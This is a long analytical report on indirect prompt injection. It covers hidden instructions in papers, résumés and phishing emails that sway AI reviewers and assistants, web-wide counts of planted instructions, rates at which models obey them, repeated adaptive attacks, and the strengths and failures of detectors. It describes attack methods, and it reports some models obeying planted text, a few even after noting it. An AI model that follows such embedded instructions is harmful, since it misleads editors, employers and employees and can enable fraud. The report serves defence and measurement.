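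When models resisted a hidden instruction, their output rarely mentioned it. For the three leading families, the output mentioned a hidden instruction in only 1.4 per cent of trials. A teacher or editor would therefore get a fair mark but no warning that the author had tried to cheat.

A good underlying model may not be enough if the system around it is weak. *Beyond Imitation* (October 2026) tested several systems built specifically for reviewing papers. It used 50 rejected papers, each with added text meant to influence an AI reviewer. The text strongly influenced the reviews from every system. Its effect on scores varied more and was only mild for two systems under one of the two scoring methods.

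Authors may not need hidden text to influence an AI reviewer. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrites only a paper's abstract, about 3.5 per cent of the text, until the reviewer rates the paper more highly. The experiments and conclusions stay the same. The method succeeded more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. Some versions exaggerated the results, while others aimed to keep the original meaning. A filter for invisible text would find nothing in such a paper, and a version that keeps the meaning is hard to tell from good editing. Few people would call this a security incident, but it changes the recommendation just as a hidden command does.

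### Medical papers and images

The medical experiments raise the further concern that a manipulated model may overlook mistakes. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* describes a test of four versions of one urology paper, one sound and three with a flaw inserted in the methods, results or discussion. The researchers gave the versions to three small commercial models, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, with and without hidden praise and instructions, and repeated each combination 30 times.

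*Invisible Text Injection*, a closely related preprint, reports that hidden text raised acceptance by the models from 0 per cent to nearly 100 per cent and made them significantly worse at detecting the paper's flaws. A reviewer might discount an over-generous verdict but still rely on the model to point out a statistical error. Telling the models to be stricter did not reliably help, according to a summary of the research in Tomorrow's Publisher, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). The test used one paper and small models that are all now old, so it is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

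Baxi and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Clusmann and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, on prompt injection against models that interpret images in cancer medicine. A successful attack there would mislead a doctor rather than an editor. The paper is early work on the subject, and developers have since replaced the models it covers.

### An email with two readers

Criminals can also use slanted advice as a step towards theft. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails addressed both the employee and the employee's AI assistant. The employee saw what looked like ordinary internal correspondence with a password-protected attachment, which email filters have trouble inspecting. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. Hidden instructions in the same email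 could make an assistant present it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

The sender's address belonged to a public-sector organisation, which helped the email get past filters that judge a message by its sender's reputation. The next safeguard would have been the employee's own suspicion, but employees may be less wary of a strange attachment after their own assistant has called the message important.

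Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add an urgent task to its summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed that advice would send money to the attacker from the normal account, with no malware involved. This example fits the definition of a quiet incident better than the phishing campaign, where the attachment might still set off an alarm when it ran.

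Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine's account does not mention any employee who opened the attachment or paid an invoice because of a summary. The examples show what attackers are trying, and they weaken the idea that slanted advice comes mainly from people seeking favourable treatment.

### From a moved score to a changed decision

Several things besides the chatbot's obedience must happen before a hidden instruction changes the decision on a paper. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of reviewers use a chatbot and half of those give it the whole manuscript. The chatbot obeys the hidden text four times in five, half of those reviewers keep its verdict, and one favourable review changes the decision for one paper in five. The chance that the instruction changes the decision through any one reviewer is then about 1 per cent, even though the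 chatbot obeys 80 per cent of the time when given the manuscript.

Only some of these steps have been measured. In 2026, the organisers of ICML, another large AI conference, ran a randomised comparison of two policies, one that banned reviewers from using language models and one that allowed limited use. The experiment's report is *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) notes that 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. That second result does not show that hidden text is harmless, because the experiment did not compare manipulated papers with honest ones.

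The same conference provided the best field evidence that hidden text gets into real reviews. Its organisers hid instructions in every submitted paper for any AI system reading it to use certain telltale phrases. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), this identified hundreds of reviewers who had misused language models. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that the conference rejected those reviewers' own papers, which affected about 2 per cent of authors. So a real reviewer can paste in an AI system's text without noticing what hidden instructions have added. But a harmless phrase is easier to miss than an unjustified recommendation, and the trap did not test whether reviewers would have passed on a false verdict.

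Most AI reviews still pass through people before a decision is made. In the largest deployment so far, organisers of the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). King and Worthington argue that AI reviews are now better than those of well-paid human experts. If journals therefore rely on AI reviews alone, hidden text will have fewer checks to get past. Résumé screening may already be closer to relying on AI alone. If an employer interviews only the candidates at the top of an automated ranking, moving up a few places can decide who gets an interview, and nobody reads the résumés below the cutoff.

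Slanted advice may well be more common than theft, but the public record is a poor guide to how much more common. About 2,000 of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined, or one per cent, contained hidden text, whereas no theft through a planted link appears to be publicly confirmed. This compares attempts to slant advice with successful thefts. Attempts to slant advice are also easier to find, because an applicant's hidden text stays in the employer's files and a company's button stays on its public website, while a competent thief tries to leave no trace. Even an accurate count would not settle which problem is worse, since one stolen set of takeover papers could do more damage than thousands of résumés with hidden text.

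Confirmed losses from slanted advice are scarce. In the clearest case from publishing, Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper that contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November. Tomorrow's Publisher adds that the authors confirmed inserting the instruction into a revised manuscript. Although the journal published the paper, the reviewers may never have used an AI system, or may have accepted the paper on its merits. Tomorrow's Publisher cites a warning from Zhicheng Lin, who has written about such manuscripts, that the presence of a hidden prompt does not show how often it changed the outcome.

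Outside publishing, the security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) that prompt injection of any kind had only a handful of confirmed victims. That count may miss victims of skewed advice in particular. A company that picked the wrong supplier because of skewed advice has a signed contract and probably a product that works, so it has no particular reason to investigate, unlike a firm whose files turn up in a competitor's hands.

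## The view that most attempts are crude and fail

A third group of observers thinks Darktrace found only a handful of confirmed victims because there are few to find. In their view, planted instructions are common, but most are jokes or clumsy experiments, and current models ignore nearly all of them. The best evidence for this comes from two teams that searched the public web for instructions other people had planted, instead of writing their own attacks. Both teams are somewhat more worried than their data might suggest.

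### What Google found on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search through Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. The archive consists mostly of static pages, including blogs, forums and comments. It leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling.

Google's researchers filtered the pages in three stages. Software first picked out pages with well-known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google's model Gemini then judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results. The first stage would have been nearly useless alone, since most of its matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted planted instructions to explain them.

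Most of the genuine instructions were harmless or self-serving. Pranksters hid text telling AI systems to change their tone. Some site owners wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their businesses. Still others tried to keep AI systems out, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some attempts to delete the files on the computers of people using AI assistants. It considered both crude and thought most came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Security researchers had published working prompts for data theft during 2025, but Google did not see significant numbers of attacks that used them. It concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

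However, detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute count, and Khodayari and colleagues likewise note that its report doesn't estimate how common planted instructions are. The rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 pages to 33, but not if it was from 25,000 to 33,000. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because AI systems can now do enough to be worth attacking and attackers can use AI to automate the work.

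### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues provide the count that Google left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. After checking all 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in every 124,000.

These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. Site operators had planted about 81 per cent of the instructions on their own sites. Less than 2 per cent came from visitors' comments and similar contributions, which an outsider could use to reach readers of a trusted site.

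The researchers then added material from Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers, bringing the collection to 15,387 instructions. Most were copies or slight variations of one another, and 54 templates covered 95 per cent of them. The most common template was an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers.

More than half of the instructions were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI system filling in a form to include a telltale phrase. About 1,500 promoted a product, page or person. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted only the developer's standing instructions. Some instructions fall into more than one category.

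Many of the instructions were also old. About two-thirds of the Internet Archive's copies of these pages from a year earlier already contained an injection. A criminal campaign would probably change its instructions more often.

In the same week as Google's report, the security company Forcepoint published ten malicious examples from live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that contained a PayPal link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full payment instructions. Others were meant to obtain secret access keys or delete files. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools rather than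 isolated experiments.

The security company Zscaler later documented two campaigns that combined planted instructions with an older trick, manipulating search results so that AI agents would find the attackers' sites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, one site posed as documentation for programming software and told agents they had to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to rank it first.

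### How often models obey

Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites with 26 language models. Four, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model was fooled when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. The attacks could therefore work, but they depended on a weak model or missing context.

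Khodayari and colleagues ran a larger test. They drew 100 different instructions at random from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages on which they had found them. Each model received every page in four forms:

- plain text, without any of the page's formatting code
- the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display and what to hide
- the server's raw response, which also includes technical headers that a reader never sees
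- a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it.

This made 5,200 runs, and the researchers read every output.

| Form of the page | Model followed the planted instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Over all the runs, models followed the injected instructions 81 times, or 1.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models given plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to the fact that HTML can show a model that a sentence is in a hidden part of the page, whereas in plain text the same sentence looks like any other.

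The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading, because many of these pages were too long for the smaller models to process. Excluding the failed runs raises the rates to about 1.4 and 0.3 per cent. That correction may be too small, since the failures were concentrated among the models most likely to follow injected instructions, but the rates would probably still be well below the plain-text rate. The plain-text rate is more relevant to an organisation whose software extracts plain text from files before the model reads them, as in the hospital example.

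In many of these runs, obeying the planted instruction did little damage. A model that switches to German or returns random numbers has failed at its task, but its user will notice. The test did not measure whether an agent that obeyed would go on to send an email or make a payment. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, so a warning in the output does not prove that the model resisted.

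### What developers report about newer models

Developers now test their models against much better attacks than those on the public web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In June, Anthropic had reported that the previous version, Mythos 5, achieved the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), quoting the June document, reports that attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

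These results support the view that most attempts are crude and fail, though they come from a company reporting on its own products. A large outside test was less reassuring. Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an AI agent without its user noticing. British and American government AI institutes helped design it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that attacks succeeded against all 13 models.

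*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and advertises its benchmark as the only known one with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, Gemini 4 Carbon withstood the attacks in every other known benchmark it was tested on.

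### One try and two hundred tries

How safe a model appears depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. According to figures VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking and no added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. These results do not transfer directly to an office assistant that answers questions from email, because it works in a different setting.

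Repeating an attack helps partly because a language model's output usually varies from run to run, so an instruction that fails once may succeed the next time. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack with a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt would then have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

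The formula overstates what repetition alone achieves, because real attempts are not independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of 200 would be almost certain to succeed, yet in about a fifth of cases all 200 failed against Opus 4.6. Some combinations of task and attack apparently fail repeatedly, while others succeed quickly.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41 per cent of individual attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. If 0.41 per cent is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to beat.

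Attackers can also learn from their failures and change the wording. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports a test of this by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They trained small models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. With this protection, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, but attackers that kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected model, so the 10 per cent describes known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

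The same researchers found that training on more attacks does not necessarily make a model safer. One automated tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and another 4,282. Unfamiliar attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. The sample is small, but the pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A developer's claim to have tested a product against thousands of attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different those attacks were.

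More researchers now use tests that adapt to the model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates individual variables. This can help separate the effect of the model from that of the attack's wording or the task.

An attacker gets no feedback from a stranger's mailbox, but can often subscribe to the same product and practise there, much as Cato's researchers tested their prompts for ReLeak. The target organisation may then receive a single email refined through hundreds of earlier failures. The relevant success rate for such an attack is therefore the rate after many tries, although a change to the model or its filters can spoil the attacker's preparation.

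### Attacks the scans would miss

Both web scans began by searching for phrases that the researchers already associated with planted instructions. Crude attempts tend to use these phrases, and the scans would miss any attack that didn't. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 per cent of the instructions they found tried to override the AI system's task directly, but this is partly because they searched for phrases that do so. The finding that a few templates dominate has the same weakness. The scans show many crude attempts, but they can't show what share of all attempts is crude.

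A search for such phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned an AI system. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss disguised wording, non-English instructions and text inside images. They describe their count as a lower bound.

The selection also affects their test of whether models follow injected instructions, because the 100 instructions came from the same collection. Developers know these phrases too and can train models to ignore them. ChatGPT and Gemini followed the better-disguised instructions from Torrielli's team about four times in five. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results can't be compared directly, but the gap is too large to assume that the low rates on web pages apply to carefully written attacks.

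Public pages are also an unlikely place to find an attack on a particular organisation. An attacker who wants a hospital's assistant to read an instruction can email the hospital or upload a proposal instead of waiting for the assistant to visit a web page. Common Crawl contains no private mail, shared files or uploaded applications. Khodayari and colleagues point out that even a public site can show planted text only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

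Attempts can be far more common where outsiders have a direct interest in the outcome. About 1 per cent of hireEZ's résumés contained an attempt, more than a thousand times the rate per page that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Most of those résumés contained only planted data, which neither web scan looked for. Such scans would also miss false claims planted about a supplier.

None of this shows that many sophisticated attacks remain undiscovered. An attacker who uses careful wording and private channels would leave little trace in these scans, so the results would look much the same whether or not such attackers exist. The scans are good evidence that the open web is not full of working data-theft instructions, but much weaker evidence about mail and files.

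### How a low success rate still produces incidents

A planted instruction causes an incident only if an assistant reads it, it influences the model, and the result does harm. Neither web scan tracked real instructions through all of these steps. A count of planted instructions therefore overstates the number of incidents, but a low success rate can make that number seem smaller than it is, because it also depends on the number of attempts.

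In an invented example, attackers send a total of a million emails with planted instructions to 5,000 organisations in a year. Filters stop 90 per cent, which leaves 100,000. AI assistants read a fifth of those, or 20,000, while answering employees' questions. They follow the planted instructions in one in 200, or 100 emails. Of those 100, 20 lead to incidents in which data leaks or a decision changes. In the other 80, another safeguard stops the attack or the effect is trivial.

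Only one email in 50,000 succeeded, and each organisation had about a 1 in 250 chance of an incident that year. A security manager at one of them could reasonably put other dangers first. An insurer covering all 5,000 would have 20 claims, if anyone discovered the incidents. If developers made the model ten times as resistant, attackers could still cause 20 incidents by sending ten times as many emails, provided the filters stopped no more than 90 per cent of them.

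The total also depends on whether the average success rate of one in 200 is the same for every wording. The model might obey any of the emails one time in 200, or it might always obey one wording in 200 and never the others. Attackers who send a random mixture would expect 20 incidents in either case. But if one wording always works, attackers who practise can find it and send nothing else. The model would then obey all 20,000 emails that assistants read, and a fifth of those, or 4,000, would become incidents.

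Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. A filter may also recognise a message that arrives in thousands of mailboxes. To avoid this, an attacker could send the successful wording to a few valuable targets and keep using it until the developer found and fixed the weakness.

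## Whether hidden instructions can be found before a model reads them

The example of a million emails assumed that filters stop nine planted instructions in ten. Some detectors do at least that well, but only on certain kinds of content, and many of them also flag large numbers of harmless documents. A typical detector gives each text a score, and the organisation sets a threshold above which it blocks the text or alerts someone. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

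### Detectors that read the text

The simplest detectors search for phrases common in known attacks. They are fast, but they can't distinguish an attack from an article that quotes one, which is why most of the first matches Google found on the web were harmless.

A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from labelled examples to separate attacks from ordinary text. Meta and the security company Protect AI both publish such classifiers. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set three of them to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and then tested them on emails and tables with an instruction added. One group of instructions told the AI system to change the form of its answer, for example by translating it, and the classifiers missed 69, 69 and 97 per cent of these. They scored the missed texts as almost certainly safe, so a stricter threshold would not have helped much.

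Detection depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. The larger of Meta's two classifiers missed only 22 per cent of the instructions to insert a scam or misinformation. It had apparently learned to recognise harmful content more than instructions in places where they don't belong.

A developer can also ask a second language model to judge whether a text contains an injection. This judge has to read the attacker's text, so the text can influence it. When Biswas added a sentence telling the judge that the content was safe, the share of attacks it missed rose from 71 to 81 per cent. The same sentence made the classifiers more likely to flag the text.

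Known-answer detection uses a model's tendency to follow planted instructions to test a document for them. As *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains, the detector asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, something in the document has probably diverted the model. Like most detectors, this one relies on the document containing an instruction, so it tends to miss planted data that contains none.

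Other detectors use signals inside a model, which represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the list for the last token at one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the text probably contains an instruction. Its weights came from training on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an added instruction. The method failed at every layer of a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this training creates the signal.

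Zou and colleagues compared their detector with eight others. The figures are averages over several collections of texts.

| Detector | Method | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Trained classifier | 10.1% | 75.9% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | Trained classifier | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| InjecGuard | Trained classifier | 8.2% | 66.3% |
| PIGuard | Trained classifier | 0.7% | 70.2% |
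| PromptArmor | Second model as judge | 1.3% | 45.9% |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer detection | 33.6% | 10.4% |
| AttentionTracker | Signals inside a model | 32.8% | 55.3% |
| TaskTracker | Signals inside a model | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| PIShield | Signals inside a model | 0.5% | 1.4% |

PIShield's developers ran this comparison, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The averages also hide how badly some detectors handle long texts. DataSentinel flagged almost none of the short harmless texts but all of the long ones, and much of what an office assistant reads is long. PIShield's developers acknowledge that it responds to any instruction in a document, and harmless documents such as a scanner's manual contain many instructions.

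### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A detector that reads only a document's extracted text can't tell whether a person could see those words on the page. The detector in *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) therefore compares the text with an image of the page. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known instructions to a model. It then makes an image of the part of the page containing each passage and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the words in that image. Words that appear in the extracted text but not in the image are hidden, regardless of the method used to hide them.

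PhantomLint raised three alarms, all false, on 3,257 papers accepted by the ICML conference in 2025, a rate of about 0.09 per cent. The organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, so either the authors removed them before publication or the tool missed them. PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected. But most of these documents came from web searches for typical phrases, and the tool's first step looks for similar phrases, so the result is little evidence that it can find instructions with unusual wording.

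A detector needs to examine a PDF before it is reduced to plain text, because that step discards the colours, type sizes and positions that would show text was hidden. Many systems run the detector only afterwards. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested detectors on PDFs they had generated themselves. Meta's classifier, given only the extracted text, caught 25 per cent of the files with hidden instructions. A detector that also used the structure of the file caught 971 of 973, with 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files.

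### What hireEZ found in its résumés

The résumé study by Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to 196,682 real résumés from two collections. One held 83,277 résumés, dated July 2024 to November 2025, from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other held 113,405 résumés, going back to July 2019, from employers' applicant-tracking systems.

The researchers built two detectors. The first is a cascade that starts with simple rules to flag tiny type, text close to the background colour and text that leaves hardly any ink on the page. These rules flag about 2 per cent of résumés. A language model then reads only the flagged excerpts and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. The second detector gives an image-capable model the pages and the extracted text, and asks which text is not visible on the pages. It took about 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, while the cascade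 took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent.

Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés from the first collection, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Hidden injections confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

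Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct. If the samples are typical, all 517 of the shared cases and 60 per cent of the cascade's other 276 alerts were correct. That is about 683 of 793 alerts, a precision of 86.1 per cent. The image comparison's precision was 92.7 per cent. The cascade's false alarms were mostly decorative text and leftovers from document conversion, while the image comparison sometimes flagged plainly visible text as missing.

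Zhang and colleagues used the cascade for the full count because it was much cheaper. It flagged 993 résumés in the first collection (1.19 per cent) and 1,037 in the second (0.91 per cent), 2,030 in all. They call the resulting 1 per cent a conservative lower bound, which is a little too confident, because the figure falls to about 0.9 per cent if 14 per cent of the alerts were false throughout. Missed cases would raise it, but the check of 100 unflagged résumés can't show by how much. The check found none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, or some 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors found.

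General-purpose detectors did poorly on the same material. The researchers assembled 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden injections. PromptGuard found 5, and PromptArmor, a research method that shares its name with the security vendor, found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged so many clean résumés that its precision was 0.9 per cent, slightly below the 1 per cent that would result from flagging every résumé.

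One reason was length, since a few planted words are easy to miss in a long résumé. The more basic reason was that over 90 per cent of the injections in each collection were data injections, such as a hidden list of programming languages. Such a list reads the same as a visible one, so it can be identified only by the fact that it is hidden.

### A recent attack or an old trick

According to the study's summary, hidden injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, which seems to conflict with the recent decline shown in its results. In the long-running collection, the share with hidden injections stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent by late 2025. In the newer collection, it fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 per cent.

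The summary is right about 2024 compared with earlier years, and about the estimated number of manipulated résumés in the newer collection. That number kept growing because the total number of résumés grew faster than the manipulated share fell. The summary is wrong if read to mean that a growing share of applicants cheated in 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the decline, but they did not test either explanation.

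Hardly any employer used a language model to screen applicants in 2019, so the hidden skills in résumés from that year must have been meant for older software that searched for keywords. Much of the 1 per cent may also have been meant for such software rather than for language models. The share in late 2025 was no higher than before the boom in chatbots, which supports this reading.

The objection seriously weakens the claim that 1 per cent of applicants attack AI systems. A firmer count would include only résumés with explicit instructions, which made up 9.5 per cent of the cases in the newer collection and 4.3 per cent in the other. That comes to about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400. The applicant's intention matters less to the employer, because a language model that receives the extracted text will read the hidden skills whichever program the applicant had in mind. The study had no data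 on who was interviewed or hired, so it is unknown whether the hidden text changed anyone's chances.

### When attacks are rare

A detector's precision depends on the base rate, the share of examined documents that are malicious. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of malicious documents the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags, precision is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). As an invented example, suppose an organisation runs a detector on 100,000 documents. The detector catches 90 per cent of the malicious documents and flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and an analyst spends five minutes on each alert.

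| | 10 malicious documents | 1,000 malicious documents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 900 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | 990 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 48% |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 100 |
| Analyst's time | 84 hours | 158 hours |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the first column, the analyst reviews about 112 alerts for every real attack. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one too, even if it is real. Automatic blocking would save the 84 hours but would also stop about 1,000 legitimate invoices, applications and letters. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about a hundredth of what it was.

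For the same reason, the hireEZ cascade would be less precise where injections are rarer. Its precision was 86.1 per cent in a collection where about one résumé in a hundred contained an injection, and it falsely flagged roughly 0.18 per cent of the harmless résumés. At that rate, a collection of 100,000 documents with only 10 malicious ones would produce about 180 false alerts, and precision would be around 5 per cent.

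The invented detector also performs better than real detectors did in some recent tests. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) set its detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and found that they caught between 0.9 and 12.5 per cent of attacks. It concluded that none was fit for automatic blocking under those conditions, although the test deliberately mixed unfamiliar kinds of text. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that watch an agent's behaviour instead of its documents. One that scored well on a standard measure produced 12.2 false alerts for every correct one when 2 per cent of the cases were attacks.

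Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with pages that a deployed AI browser agent had read over a year, including about 603,000 that its classifier had flagged as possible injections. They added pages that matched known phrases and removed duplicates, which gave them nearly 1.1 million candidates. Three language models then voted on each page and accepted only 58,036, or 5.3 per cent. Even if the classifier had flagged every accepted page, about nine in ten of its flags would have been wrong by this standard.

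The same researchers tested whether current models could detect injections, using pairs of pages that were identical except that one contained an injection. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score but flagged 14 to 15 per cent of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5 per cent of them but missed more attacks than GPT-6 Astra. A small detector trained for the task flagged between 1.4 and 7.4 per cent of the clean pages, depending on the page format. It cost about 18 cents per thousand pages, compared with at least $19 for the leading models. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection.

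A detector's average false-alarm rate may not apply to a particular department. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with a nearly perfect score on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Training the detector on invented examples of such prompts fixed the problem for other invented examples but not for prompts taken from public sources. A company's security staff, who often share articles about prompt injection, might therefore get the most false alarms.

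A second check can make the workload manageable if its mistakes are largely independent of the first check's. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the false alerts in the first column and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, the analyst would have about 18 alerts to read, eight of them real. The hireEZ cascade works this way. An organisation can also screen most strictly where hidden instructions are likely to be more common, as in job applications and bids.

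### When the attacker adapts

All these detection rates come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that four detectors mostly failed once attackers could adapt to them, though such detectors could still stop some unsophisticated attempts. By contrast, Zou and colleagues report that their detector, PIShield, missed at most 2 per cent of attacks from an adversary with full knowledge of it. They suggest that making an instruction more effective also makes it easier to detect. But they tested PIShield themselves with a single automated method, which is a weaker test than letting outsiders try several.

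Developers can retrain the detector on the new attacks, but this can increase false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes misleading pop-ups that compromised two web agents in about nine cases out of ten. After retraining, the detector stopped all of them, but it had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Its false-alarm rate on pages with legitimate notices rose from 1.1 per cent to 39 per cent for one agent and 77 per cent for the other.

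Screening can still help against attacks that get past the assistant's own judgement. Chen and colleagues tested whether a model that had followed a planted instruction could detect the attack when asked separately whether the page contained one. It flagged the page about three-quarters of the time. Models apparently overlook some attacks while working on a task but recognise them when asked to look. An attacker who tests attacks against both the assistant and its detector may still get past both.

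### What gets through

Screening works best on text that an outsider has hidden in a PDF or web page by a common method. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text can catch a hidden list of skills as well as a hidden command, with few false alarms, if this happens before the system discards the layout. Detectors that read only the text do reasonably well on familiar commands and openly harmful instructions, but badly on hidden keywords.

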